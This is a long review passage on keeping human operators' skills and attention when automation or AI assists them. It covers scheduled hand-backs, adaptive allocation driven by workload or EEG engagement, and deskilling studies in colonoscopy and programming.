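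Planted failures avoid the risks of transferring control, but an operator who has seen many of them may mistake a real fault for another test. A false threat in a bag is fairly harmless because the screener can only flag it, and the software then explains that it was a test. But a false reading in a chemical plant could lead the operator to shut a valve that should stay open. To prevent this, the software would have to intercept the response before it reached the plant, or the designer would have to confine planted faults to displays where a response changes nothing. Planted faults also give the operator no practice in controlling the process.

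### What a hand-back costs

Hancock objected to hand-backs on the grounds that every transfer of control is an opportunity for trouble. There was no sign of this in the 1991 experiment. Twenty-four non-pilots worked in 30-minute cycles, doing all three tasks by hand for ten minutes, leaving one to the software for ten, and then taking it back for the last ten. A control group did all three tasks by hand throughout. The people who had a task automated did no worse in the last ten minutes than in the first ten.

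The test could easily have missed a brief lapse, because the researchers averaged steering error over the whole ten minutes. If a participant's error doubled for the first six seconds after taking over, the average would rise by only 1 percent. A lapse that short could matter a great deal in an aircraft close to the ground or a car in traffic.

*When automation fails* (Stasch and Mack, 2025) examined the first two seconds after a takeover. Its 48 participants did four tasks on an updated version of the same simulation, with automatic steering that failed half the time in one condition. When told to put steering first, participants steered slightly more accurately just after a takeover than when told to treat all tasks equally. But they responded to fewer signals on the gauges (4.7 on average, down from 5.4) and fewer radio calls (1.4, down from 1.65). The two steering averages round to the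 same figure, which makes the losses on the other tasks look large by comparison. Because the automation failed so often, participants also had good reason to expect a takeover.

Returning a task to the operator also temporarily removes any help the automation was giving. In the 1991 experiment, people steered more accurately when the software took over either the engine task or fuel management, at least early on. It therefore makes sense to schedule these returns for quiet periods.

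Frequent switching may also harm performance. In another experiment in Morrison's collection, participants switched the automatic steering on between three and ten times in 20 minutes, and those who switched more often performed worse. The researchers treated this as preliminary evidence that very short cycles are harmful. But participants controlled the switching in half of the sessions, and those who were struggling may have switched the automatic steering on more often.

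The right spacing depends on how fast the gain fades. Suppose detection starts at p₀ percent just after a hand-back, falls by r percentage points a minute, and must not drop below a minimum of m. The automation can then run for

T = (p₀ − m) / r

minutes before the next hand-back. If p₀ is 75, r is 1 and m is 60, T is 15 minutes. With ten-minute hand-backs, the operator would be doing the task by hand for 40 percent of the time, which gives up much of the benefit of automating it. These numbers are invented, and the experiments provide no dependable value for r. They also used hand-backs of ten minutes, so they don't show whether two minutes would work nearly as well.

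A real fault can also occur during a hand-back. If an operator has manual control for 10 minutes in every 50, a fault at a random moment has a one-in-five chance of occurring in that period. If control takes 40 seconds to settle, as it did in the driving simulator, about one fault in 75 will occur during those 40 seconds. An operator who is already controlling the process may notice the fault sooner, but may also mistake it for the result of a clumsy correction, as Bainbridge warned, and will have less attention left to investigate.

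If an alarm sounds during a hand-back, it might be better to leave control where it is until the operator asks for the automation, provided the display makes clear who is controlling what. Cancelling the hand-back immediately is not obviously safer, because the operator then has to deal with a second transfer as well as the fault. Before starting a hand-back, the system could check for heavy traffic, open alarms or an unusual process state, but it can't check for a fault it has not detected.

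Some operators can't take back the main task when they most need it to stay attentive. Airline crews, for example, have to keep the autopilot on during the long, quiet hours of high cruise. They would have to do a different task by hand, such as working out the aircraft's position from radio beacons and comparing it with the flight computer's. That would let them practice navigating without the computer while leaving the flight path unchanged.

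### Restored attention and retained skill

The 1996 experiment measured how many failures people caught in the 40 minutes after a hand-back, and Kaber and Endsley measured performance, awareness and workload as people worked. Neither retested people after months without practice, but the hand-back experiments are sometimes taken as evidence about skill. *Triggering adaptive automation in naval command and control* cites seven studies together, including those published in 1996 and 2004, for a list of benefits that includes maintaining skills that would otherwise deteriorate. It does not specify which study supports which benefit.

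The overview in Morrison's collection also concludes that short cycles of automation have "no negative consequences for manual task skills". In the 1991 experiment, each automated period lasted ten minutes, and no one would expect a manual skill to fade in that time. The participants were also beginners who had practised for five minutes before the first session, and their manual performance was still improving at the end. The experiment therefore can't show how an expert's skill decays.

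People in the hand-back experiment could already press the key, so their improvement must have come from watching more closely or responding more readily. This kind of hand-back would help an operator who has forgotten how to restart a plant notice the failure sooner, but it would not improve their ability to restart it.

Scheduled returns to manual control might preserve skill if they added up to enough practice. Ten minutes on each of 100 shifts would give an operator nearly 17 hours of manual work, far more than many get now. But these returns tend to happen in calm conditions, when transferring control is safest, so operators would not practice most of the situations in which a real takeover is hard.

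An employer could test whether scheduled returns to manual control improve operators' unaided performance. Some crews would take manual control regularly for six months while others worked as usual, and then both groups would handle a failure that neither had rehearsed, without help from the automation. The test would have to come at the start of a shift, before any crew had taken manual control that day. Otherwise, the crews with scheduled returns might do better only because they had just been paying attention.

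## Allocation of control that adapts to workload and operator state

A fixed schedule returns control to the operator at set intervals, regardless of how the operator is coping. Adaptive allocation bases the timing on measurements of workload and operator state. If those measurements are poor, control is transferred at the wrong moments, and every transfer carries the risks that Hancock warned about.

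### Inside the control loop

An adaptive system repeatedly collects signals, uses them to estimate the operator's workload or engagement, and moves a task between person and machine if the estimate crosses a threshold. Moving the task changes how busy the operator is, which changes the next set of signals.

*Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2025) describes a desktop flight simulation at the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory in which the pilot must steer, watch warning lights, retune radios and balance fuel tanks at the same time. The team used a computer model to assign a workload score to each of 192 combinations of these jobs. The system looks up the scores for the past ten seconds and, because the scenario is scripted, for the next five. When workload rises above a red line, the system selects the job whose removal should reduce workload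 the most. When workload falls below a green line, it selects a job to give back to the pilot.

The gap between the two thresholds limits rapid switching. With a single threshold, an estimate hovering around it would send a task back and forth between the operator and the automation. Designers can also average the signal over a longer period or set a minimum time between switches, but either change makes the system slower to help an operator who really is overloaded.

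The system can change how much help it gives, or only draw the operator's attention to something, without transferring a whole task. *A Systematic Review of Ground-Truth Labeling and Prediction* (Das, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) describes a driving simulator that adjusted the strength of its steering assistance according to where drivers looked and how hard they turned the wheel. The 24 drivers reported less workload and kept their lane better than with fixed assistance. Gradual changes like these avoid a sudden takeover, although drivers may find it harder to tell how much of the steering they are doing.

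Designers also have to decide what happens when the operator disagrees with a switch in control. The system may impose the switch, require the operator's permission, or make the switch but let the operator reverse it.

### Choosing a trigger

The triggers in use fall into four broad groups, which systems can also combine.

| Trigger | What the system uses | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
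| Events | A flight phase, an alarm, a known busy period | Operators can see the switch coming | Misses trouble that nobody foresaw |
| Performance | Response times, errors, missed signals | Needs no sensors on the operator | Reacts only after performance has slipped |
| Physiology | Brain waves, heart rate, pupil size | Works even when the operator is only watching | Signals are noisy and vary between people |
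| Model | Workload calculated from the tasks under way | Can look ahead if the tasks are known | Can't detect that a particular operator is tired or ill |

Performance triggers suit people who are busy with manual work. But a fallback operator watching an autopilot may go an hour without doing anything the system could score, which is one reason researchers turned to physiological measures. Montgomery (2001), in *Effects of Selected Task Performance Criteria at Initiating Adaptive Task Reallocations*, points out that performance and physiological triggers both respond to moment-to-moment changes and can therefore switch modes so often that operators lose track of which mode the system is in. Switches tied to planned events are easier to follow but less useful in an emergency that doesn't follow the plan.

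### A loop driven by brain waves

Researchers at NASA's Langley Research Center built a loop that used an electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity from electrodes on the scalp. Pope, Bogart and Bartolome (1995) compared several ways of calculating engagement from it and found that this one worked best:

E = β / (α + θ)

The letters β, α and θ stand for the signal's power in the beta (13 to 22 Hz), alpha (8 to 13 Hz) and theta (4 to 8 Hz) bands. Beta tends to rise as people become more alert, while alpha and theta tend to fall, so a higher E should mean greater engagement.

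*Empirical Analysis of EEG and ERPs for Psychophysiological Adaptive Task Allocation* (Prinzel, Pope and colleagues, 2001) describes a version that multiplies the engagement index by 20, which only changes the scale. Every two seconds, the system updates the index's average over the past 20 seconds and compares it with the person's own average while sitting quietly before the session. The person has to steer when the index is below this baseline, and the software steers when it is above.

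This example of the loop uses invented numbers. Suppose a person's baseline powers are 10 for beta, 12 for alpha and 8 for theta. The baseline index is then 20 × 10 / (12 + 8) = 10. While the software steers, beta falls to 8 and the other two stay the same, so the index falls to 8. Once the 20-second average of the index drops below 10, the person gets the steering back. Beta then rises to 12, which raises the index to 12.

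The average lags behind the readings because it covers ten of them, and each 12 that replaces an 8 raises it by only 0.4. If all ten readings were 8 at the start, the average passes 10 on the sixth update, 12 seconds after the person began steering, and the software takes over again. The average then stays the same for eight seconds, because new 8s are replacing old 8s. It falls below 10 twelve seconds after the software took over. The loop settles into one switch every 12 seconds, or 80 in a 16-minute session. In the experiment by Prinzel and colleagues, the real loop made about 69 switches in 16 minutes, or one every 14 seconds.

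Separate thresholds at 9 and 11 would lengthen the interval in this example to only 16 seconds. They would be more useful for preventing switches caused by small random fluctuations around 10. To keep people steering for two minutes, a designer would have to make that the minimum, and anyone who became overloaded just after taking control might then wait nearly two minutes for relief.

### Why reversing the rule destabilizes the loop

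The normal rule produces *negative feedback*, in which the system's response opposes the change that triggered it. Reversing the rule produces *positive feedback*, which reinforces the change.

| Engagement | Normal rule (negative feedback) | Reversed rule (positive feedback) |
|---|---|---|
| Below baseline | Person steers, so engagement tends to rise | Software steers, so engagement tends to fall further |
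| Above baseline | Software steers, so engagement tends to fall | Person steers, so engagement tends to rise further |

Under the reversed rule, the person in the worked example would never get the steering back, because the software would keep steering while the index was below 10, and the index would stay at 8 while the software steered.

Pope and colleagues used the reversal to test their candidate indices. An index unrelated to who was steering would cross the threshold about equally often under both rules. A good index should produce frequent, regular switches under the normal rule, and longer, more variable periods in each mode under the reversed one.

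The earlier comparison tested only six people. Freeman (1995) repeated it with 36 in *Functional Relationships Among Monitoring Performance*, assigning 12 to each of three indices. The index that combined all three bands again produced more switches under the normal rule, throughout three 16-minute trials. The other two, β/α and 1/α, showed no consistent pattern. *Evaluation of an adaptive automation system using three EEG indices* (Freeman, Mikulka and colleagues, 1999) seems to report the same experiment along with another, so the two publications shouldn't count as separate confirmations.

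In the 2001 experiment, the reversed rule did not lock human participants into one mode. It produced about 51 switches per session, compared with 69 under the normal rule, so much of the movement in the index probably had little to do with who was steering.

Another design fault of the early loops was that they responded to whether the index was rising or falling, regardless of its level. They would take the steering away from a drowsy person whose engagement had risen slightly but was still far below normal. Prinzel and colleagues avoided this by comparing the index with each person's baseline.

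### Did the brain-wave loop improve performance?

Freeman found that people steered slightly better under the normal rule, with an average tracking error of 11.07, compared with 12.03 under the reversed rule. Technical problems limited this comparison to 18 people. The reversed rule is also a weak baseline, because it takes work away from people as they disengage and no designer would choose it for a cockpit.

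The 2001 experiment has a better comparison. Frequent switching might help by itself, whatever triggers it. Prinzel and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which six pilots tracked a target more accurately on a 15-second cycle of automation than on a 30- or 60-second cycle. In another experiment, nine people also tracked best on the 15-second cycle but rated it as harder work.

The NASA team divided 36 students into three groups of 12 to separate the effect of the switches' timing from the effect of their frequency. In the adaptive group, each person's EEG controlled the switches. Each member of the *yoked* group got the same sequence of switches as a partner in the adaptive group, so the timing did not depend on their own engagement. The third group had a similar number of switches at random times. Everyone kept a drifting circle on a target and counted the 96 high-pitched tones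 in each session.

| Group | Tracking error, both rules | Workload rating, both rules | Tones counted, normal rule | Tones counted, reversed rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 8.55 | 63.70 | 94.32 | 83.29 |
| Yoked | 11.06 | 88.04 | 87.32 | 85.32 |
| Random timing | 10.45 | 88.50 | 84.98 | 84.32 |

The adaptive group steered more accurately than the others and reported less workload. Its advantage came from the normal rule, under which its tracking error was the lowest of any combination of group and rule. This is fairly good evidence that the timing of the switches mattered, because the yoked group had the same number of switches and amount of manual steering.

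The paper seems to misreport part of the workload result. It gives the adaptive group's ratings as 72.50 under the normal rule and 87.66 under the reversed rule, but these can't both be right, because both are above the group's average of 63.70. The two figures match the averages for all three groups combined. If the other groups rated the two rules similarly, the adaptive group's ratings must have differed by far more than 15 points.

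Under the normal rule, engagement averaged 8.23 while people steered and 11.45 while the software did. The rule gives people the steering when their engagement is low, so the lower average doesn't mean that steering made them less engaged.

The experiment included no software failures, so it can't show whether the loop would help someone notice a failure or take over. The switching would also be far too fast for most real systems. Drivers in the simulator study of regular hand-backs needed 35 to 40 seconds to settle the car in its lane, and this loop would have returned control to the automation well before they had done so.

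### Switching when performance slips

Montgomery tested triggers based on the operator's performance. Seventeen students kept the water in two reservoirs between set levels, clicked on bars that turned red, and reset any of four gauges that rose too high. The computer could take over only the gauge task.

Performance on the main task alone is a poor sign of overload, because people can keep it up by trying harder and neglecting something else. Montgomery therefore compared a trigger that used only the reservoirs with one that also used a secondary task. With each trigger, the computer either switched the gauges both to and from automatic control, or switched them only to automatic control and left the operator to take them back. In a fifth arrangement, the operator made all the switches.

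Reservoir control was similar under all five. Overall performance was best with the combined trigger when the computer automated the gauges and the operator decided when to take them back, but this gain depended on the gauges staying automated much of the time. In an earlier pilot study, operators also tended to leave the task with the computer once it was automated. Giving operators the choice may therefore do little to preserve practice if they rarely choose manual control.

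Automatic switching also led to more *mode errors*, in which people tried to reset a gauge that the computer was already handling. They were most common when the computer switched in both directions. In a follow-up experiment, Montgomery had the computer signal that a change was due and left the operator to make it, which reduced these errors.

The follow-up also compared two thresholds. One triggered a switch as soon as performance crossed a set level, while the other triggered it only if performance kept changing beyond that level. The second threshold led to better performance with less use of automation, although people did slightly worse on the secondary task. This result is compatible with the NASA team's objection to following the direction of change, because their early loop did so regardless of level, whereas Montgomery's rule also required performance to cross a set level.

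### Adaptive, adaptable and mixed control

Under adaptable allocation, the operator decides when control switches. In mixed schemes, the system proposes a switch and the operator can accept or refuse it. Jürgen Sauer and his colleagues compared adaptive with adaptable control under different levels of stress, and *Teaming With Technology* (Johnson, 2025), a review of adaptive automation, summarises their findings. Under high stress, people who decided when to switch used more active strategies and were more confident. Under low stress, no arrangement was clearly better on the main task. Performance triggers sometimes left people more tired and anxious than event triggers or adaptable control did, perhaps because losing a task after a mistake feels like a reprimand.

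The US Army study compared imposed changes in allocation with suggested ones. Twenty-four qualified Army pilots, averaging about 2,590 flight hours, each flew four ten-minute sessions. In the forced sessions, the system moved jobs without the pilot's approval. In the voluntary sessions, an on-screen switch turned red or green to suggest a change, and the pilot decided whether to make it. In half the sessions, a panel also showed the current workload estimate and the thresholds. Higher scores are better in the first four rows of the table.

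| Average result | Forced, no panel | Forced, panel | Voluntary, no panel | Voluntary, panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing the current state (0 to 1) | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Understanding the situation (0 to 1) | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Predicting what comes next (0 to 1) | 0.21 | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.54 |
| Multitasking efficiency | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.83 |
| Workload rating (0 to 100) | 61.1 | 62.2 | 61.8 | 59.9 |

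Pilots understood the situation much better when they switched tasks between manual and automatic control themselves. Workload ratings hardly differed, so they don't support Bainbridge's concern that asking for a change adds work. But the pilots noticed less of what was currently on their displays when they did the switching. Their better understanding may also be partly due to memory, because one of the questions was which tasks had been automated, and pilots were likely to remember the changes they had made.

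Vogl and colleagues also conclude that voluntary switching increased trust, although the pilots' questionnaire answers did not differ significantly. The evidence came mainly from eye tracking, particularly that pilots spent less time looking at the fuel task while it was automated. Vogl and colleagues interpreted this as trust, but the automation was designed to score only about 80 percent on that task, so looking at it less could equally be the complacency that Parasuraman and colleagues found in the 1990s.

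The advice to hide the workload panel by default is harder to accept. According to the summary, the panel made multitasking less efficient and pilots predicted events better without it, but the table of averages shows the opposite for both. The team reversed the sign of some scores before the analysis, which may have caused the discrepancy. Only the result for understanding clearly favours hiding the panel.

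Every session used the same kind of adaptive system, so the study can't be used to compare adaptive allocation with fixed automation or manual control. The study also didn't test a sudden failure. Voluntary switching could fail in that case, because a pilot who has stopped paying attention may not see the suggestion to take a task back. A mixed system could suggest the change first and impose it only if the pilot doesn't respond.

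### Estimating workload in new people

The Army team considered a loop driven by physiological signals not yet technically feasible, so it used a model instead. Das and colleagues reviewed 75 studies from 2015 to 2025 that used machine learning to estimate workload, and their findings help explain the team's view.

The software's estimates were right 85.6 percent of the time on average in 44 studies that trained and tested it on the same people, and 80.3 percent in 13 studies that tested it on new people. These were different studies with different tasks, so the gap of about five percentage points does not measure how much accuracy any one system lost. The best result on new people, 98.66 percent, came from ten men doing a simple memory task.

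Changing the task can reduce a workload estimator's accuracy more than changing the person. One system in the review was right 95.29 percent of the time at the difficulty level it was trained on, 72.2 percent across difficulty levels and 53.83 percent on a different task. An estimator tuned on an airline's routine approaches might therefore do poorly in an unfamiliar emergency, when the crew most needs it.

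It is also unclear how true workload should be defined. Forty-one of the studies used objective markers, such as task difficulty or the person's performance, and 21 used people's own ratings. Software trained on task difficulty may learn to recognise the hard version of a task without learning whether a particular person is struggling with it. Ratings given at the end of a session can't show when the workload rose.

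Even 80 percent accuracy would cause many unnecessary switches if overload is rare. Suppose an operator is overloaded in 50 of 1,000 minutes and the estimator is right 80 percent of the time in both states. It would detect 40 of the overloaded minutes but also flag 190 of the 950 normal ones, so about five out of six alarms would be false. Waiting for several alarms in a row before switching would prevent some of the unnecessary switches but delay the response to real overload.

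Of the 75 studies, only seven tested a complete loop with people in it, while 64 proposed one without testing it. Most of the successful tests were small. In one, eight licensed pilots received cues based on measurements of blood flow in the brain. They completed more of their tasks and spent longer at what the researchers considered the best level of workload.

### What the 2025 meta-analysis found

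Johnson combined the results of 35 studies published between 2000 and 2025 and measured effects with Hedges' g. Like the d used for skill decay, g is a difference measured in standard deviations. Positive values of g favour adaptive automation.

| Outcome | Average effect (g) | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Task performance | About 0.35 | 0.10 to 0.60 |
| Stand-ins for safety | About 0.30 | 0.05 to 0.55 |
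| Workload | About 0.50 | 0.25 to 0.75 |
| Trust | About 0.40 | Not reported, but wider |

An effect of 0.35 would put the average person with adaptive automation at about the 64th percentile of the comparison group. The safety result is only indirect evidence about safety, because the studies measured situation awareness and responses to simulated failures, and seldom anything like an accident rate.

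The comparison groups used either fixed automation or manual control, and the review doesn't separate the two. It is unsurprising that workload is lower with adaptive automation than with manual control, since the automation does some of the work. A designer choosing between fixed and adaptive automation needs a comparison of those two. The review does mention experiments on controlling robots in which people reported less workload with adaptive help than with either fixed help or none.

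According to Johnson, triggers based on the operator's state produced the largest gains, followed by those based on events and then those based on performance. The review gives no figures for this ranking. It probably rests on few studies of physiological loops, since the researchers in the workload review had rarely tested one.

The review's figures are approximate and suspiciously round, and it does not list the 35 studies, so readers cannot check the calculations. It describes reviewers settling disagreements through discussion and a third reviewer deciding the rest, yet it has only one author. Some of its references are also faulty. The review supports the view that adaptive automation tends to help in simulators, but not a precise estimate of how much.

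None of the 35 studies measured long-term skill retention. Two had participants do the task by hand after using the automation. One found no significant difference between people who had used adaptive support and those who had used fixed support. The other suggested a slight decline after adaptive automation. Johnson attributes this decline to the automation handling the critical parts of the task.

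### Practice on the easy cases only

That explanation suggests that two aims of adaptive allocation conflict, because a system that relieves operators when work is hard also takes away their practice at hard work. No study described here has tested this over months, so the long-term effect is inferred from how the triggers work.

Total manual hours would not show whether an operator is losing practice at hard work. Suppose an operator works 100 hours, of which 10 are hard, and the software does half the work. If the software takes over at random, the operator gets about 50 hours of manual practice, including about 5 hard ones. If it takes over in all the hard hours and 40 of the easy ones, the operator still gets 50 manual hours, but none of them are hard. If the trigger caught only 80 percent of the hard hours, the operator would get two hours of hard practice.

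Adaptive allocation is likely to leave out the kind of practice that a takeover requires. The pilots Casner and colleagues tested had the most trouble hand-flying during the missed approach, a busy phase when a workload trigger would probably increase the automation. An engagement trigger has a similar bias because it gives people work when they are under-engaged, which will often be in calm conditions.

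An overloaded pilot should still get help, because it may prevent an accident and people who are overwhelmed may learn little from the experience. Adaptive allocation also leaves operators more manual work than full automation would. Its effect on skill depends on what it replaces, and operators moving to it from manual control could lose the most skill.

Designers can reduce the conflict by choosing carefully which task to automate. If the software handles the radio rather than the flying during a difficult approach, the pilot gets relief but still practises flying. Johnson also suggests reducing the help as people become more skilled, which resembles AI assistance designed to support learning.

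Some hard cases will still be too dangerous to leave to the operator. Unlike ordinary automation, the adaptive loop can record when the work became hard and which task the software took over. An airline or plant could use these records to rebuild those situations in a simulator and have each operator work through the ones the automation had handled for them.

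## Keeping unaided skill while working with AI assistance

Many AI tools in medicine and programming advise people while they work instead of taking over the task. A doctor examining a patient's bowel still steers the camera and watches the screen, while software draws a box around anything that looks like a growth. A doctor who gets these prompts all day may search the picture less, and so get less practice at finding growths unaided, even though the doctor seems to be practicing as much as before.

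### Colonoscopy before and after AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a flexible camera through the large bowel and looks for growths (polyps) while slowly withdrawing it. Some polyps are *adenomas*, which can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Hospitals use it to judge doctors' performance because higher rates are associated with better prevention of bowel cancer.

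Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced polyp-detecting AI in November and December 2021. The centres were in a randomised trial in which the AI switched on automatically on some days and off on others, so the researchers could measure unaided performance among doctors who were also using AI regularly. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in roughly the three months before and after its introduction, leaving out the first 100 procedures at each centre while the doctors got used to the software. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged nearly 28 years of experience.

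The doctors found adenomas in 28.4 percent of patients before the AI arrived and 22.4 percent afterwards. The 95 percent confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Adjusting for the patients' age and sex made little difference. The fall varied a great deal between centres:

| Centre | Found an adenoma, before AI | Found an adenoma without AI, after its introduction |
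|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58 of 197 (29.4%) | 33 of 157 (21.0%) |
| 2 | 43 of 198 (21.7%) | 23 of 110 (20.9%) |
| 3 | 79 of 199 (39.7%) | 53 of 192 (27.6%) |
| 4 | 46 of 201 (22.9%) | 36 of 189 (19.0%) |
| All | 226 of 795 (28.4%) | 145 of 648 (22.4%) |

Most of the fall came from the two centres with the highest initial rates. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency for an unusually good spell to be followed by a more ordinary one. The rate also fell from 37.5 to 22.4 percent among the five female doctors, but only from 25.2 to 22.4 percent among the 14 male doctors, a drop that could easily be due to chance. The average fall of six points is therefore weak evidence of how much a typical doctor's rate changed.

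The doctors found about 0.06 advanced adenomas per colonoscopy in both periods. These adenomas are larger or more abnormal than others and more likely to become cancer. If the doctors did get worse, they mainly missed less dangerous growths.

### Other explanations for the fall

A simple loss of skill does not easily explain the doctors' results with AI. In the second period, they found adenomas in 25.3 percent of the patients they examined with AI, lower than their unaided rate before AI was introduced. One possibility is that their own searching had become so much worse that the software could not make up for it. Another is that the patients in the second period had fewer adenomas to find.

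The mix of patients changed between the two periods. Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more people from their waiting lists. A higher proportion of patients in the second period were men, who have more adenomas than women, but the median age was three years lower, and younger people have fewer adenomas. The researchers adjusted for age only by splitting patients into those under 60 and those 60 or over, and they did not know why more than a third of the patients had come for a colonoscopy. Unaided detection fell among women of all ages and men under 60, but not among men aged 60 or over.

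The centres also became much busier. They did 795 eligible colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, even excluding the first 100 at each centre after the AI arrived. A doctor with that many more patients might withdraw the camera faster and miss adenomas without having lost any skill. Budzyń and colleagues had no records of withdrawal times, so they could not check this.

Reduced effort is another possible cause. The doctors knew whether the AI was on, and someone who has help on some days may concentrate less on the others. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that reliance on AI made doctors less motivated and less focused when they worked without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved around the image less when polyp-detecting AI was on, and another in which people reading mammograms found fewer cancers when they expected computer support. Three months is also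 a short time for doctors with decades of experience to lose a skill, especially as they still did nearly half their colonoscopies unaided. A hospital might correct a lapse in effort within days, whereas a doctor who can no longer recognise a flat, pale adenoma needs retraining.

In a published reply, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) propose that the doctors may have redirected their skill. A doctor who trusts the software to spot polyps might spend less effort scanning each frame and more on exposing hidden parts of the bowel wall. This shift would be harmless as long as the hospital preserved the skills needed when the AI fails. But if the doctors had used the freed attention well, one would expect their AI-assisted detection rate to exceed their old unaided rate, and it did not.

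Budzyń and two of his co-authors answered this and two other letters in the same journal. They described their work as "hypothesis-generating" and asked for trials to establish whether the effect is real. Sánchez's (2026) review of AI in clinical reasoning, *Augmentation or erosion*, likewise concludes that studies of this kind do not establish how large or lasting the harm is.

### What happened when doctors stopped using AI

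A Norwegian trial followed doctors as they performed colonoscopies without AI, then with it, then without it again. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) analysed 5,013 colonoscopies by 13 doctors, each of whom aimed to do at least 100 in every period. Before the trial, six of the doctors had done more than 1,000 colonoscopies and the other seven had done between 100 and 1,000. Yuichi Mori co-wrote both this study and the Polish one.

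The Norwegian team counted colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more, because this measure did not require laboratory results.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 304 of 1,075 (28.3%) | 291 of 1,088 (26.7%) | 284 of 1,045 (27.2%) |
| Less experienced (7) | 216 of 678 (31.9%) | 257 of 651 (39.5%) | 173 of 476 (36.3%) |

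The less experienced doctors found significantly more polyps while they had the AI. Neither group's unaided performance changed significantly between the first period and the last. For the experienced doctors, the data are compatible with anything from a fall of about five percentage points to a rise of about two. A lasting loss as large as the Polish average is therefore unlikely, but a smaller one is possible.

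The two studies may not conflict. The Polish doctors were switching between days with and without AI, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may disappear once doctors stop using AI, which would fit a change in effort or habit better than a decay in skill. The Norwegian measure also excludes the smallest polyps. A decline might show up in small growths, since the Polish doctors found as many advanced adenomas as before.

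The experienced Norwegian doctors also gained nothing from the AI while they had it. Pedersen and colleagues think the doctors may have been reluctant to use it, and some found its sound signal especially disturbing. People who pay little attention to an aid are unlikely to become dependent on it, so the trial is a weak test of what happens to experienced doctors who rely on AI.

Okumura and colleagues followed a single centre for three years and found that unaided detection did not decline after it introduced AI. Doctors who already had high detection rates improved faster. But the patients examined without AI had more invasive cancers (1.8 percent, compared with 0.7 percent), despite statistical matching meant to make the two groups alike. Okumura and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Henry and East*, attribute this to unmeasured differences between the patients. Those differences, if real,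 could also have hidden a change in the doctors' skill.

None of these studies compared doctors assigned to regular AI use with similar doctors who continued without it over the same months. Budzyń and colleagues recommend a randomised crossover trial, in which each doctor works with and without AI in a random order. Researchers would also need to record withdrawal times and keep the workload steady, or the same rival explanations would remain.

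### Losing a skill and never acquiring it

The doctors in the Polish study had learned to find adenomas long before they used AI, but a trainee who has AI from the first day may never learn to find them unaided. *AI as Teammate* (Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues, 2026), a theoretical paper on medical training, calls losing a skill *deskilling* and never acquiring it *never-skilling*. It also describes *mis-skilling*, in which a learner acquires a flawed skill that looks sound, for example by absorbing an AI's plausible but wrong explanations.

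Deskilling and never-skilling need different tests and remedies. Researchers can detect deskilling by testing the same person before and after a period of AI use. Someone who never acquired the skill would show no decline, so researchers have to compare that person with people who trained without AI. Relearning is faster than learning, so a refresher course may be enough for an experienced doctor, while a doctor who always had AI would need the full training.

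Among the less experienced Norwegian doctors, unaided detection was almost exactly the same in the first and last periods, after the researchers adjusted for differences between the doctors but not between their patients. The average colonoscopy in the last period took place about 17 months after the average one in the first. AI may have done these doctors no harm, or they might have improved during those months without it. Other research cited by Pedersen and colleagues found that trainees' detection rates level off after about 300 colonoscopies, so the first explanation is reasonable, but only a comparison group could show which is correct.

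The clearest evidence on never-skilling comes from programming. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 mostly junior software engineers. All used the programming language Python regularly, but none knew Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. Shen and Tamkin randomly gave half of the engineers an AI assistant, had everyone complete two tasks with Trio and then tested them all without AI.

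The engineers with the assistant averaged 50 percent on the test, compared with 67 percent for those who wrote the code by hand. The group with the assistant finished about two minutes sooner on average, but that difference could be due to chance. The gap in scores was widest on questions about debugging (finding and fixing errors in code). This is a concern because debugging is much of what a programmer has to do when checking AI-written code.

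Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of how people used the assistant and sorted most of them into six groups:

| How they used the assistant | People | Average test score |
|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | Below 40% |
| Began by asking questions, then had it write everything | 4 | Below 40% |
| Had it find and fix their errors | 4 | Below 40% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions about that code | 2 | 65% or more |
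| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 65% or more |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% or more |

People in the last group made many errors and resolved them on their own, yet they were faster than every group except the one that had the assistant write everything. This suggests that a learner can use AI without giving up much speed or understanding. But people chose how to use the assistant, and those who asked about concepts may have been better programmers or more interested in the library. The groups are also tiny. Researchers would have to assign people to patterns of use at random to find out whether the pattern causes the difference.

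The test came straight after the tasks, so it measured what people had just learned, not how long they would retain it. Gan and Gan likewise treat the experiment as evidence about how skills form rather than an estimate of long-term deterioration. The 17-point gap therefore doesn't measure how much skill an experienced programmer loses by using AI.

### AI-free practice and other countermeasures

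The most common proposal is to have people periodically work without AI. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduled "AI-off practice", either in routine work or in simulation. Two gastroenterologists, Levartovsky and Kopylov, proposed similar practice for trainees in a letter published alongside theirs. They also proposed structured tests of competence and extra teaching on a flat type of polyp that current AI may not help doctors find.

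No trial described here has compared people who had AI-free sessions with people who used AI continuously. The Polish study is a useful warning because its doctors' unaided detection fell even though they worked without AI on a large share of days, far more than most hospitals would schedule. If AI caused the fall, switching it off regularly was not enough to prevent it. The fall may instead have had another cause, in which case the study provides no evidence that the doctors needed AI-free days.

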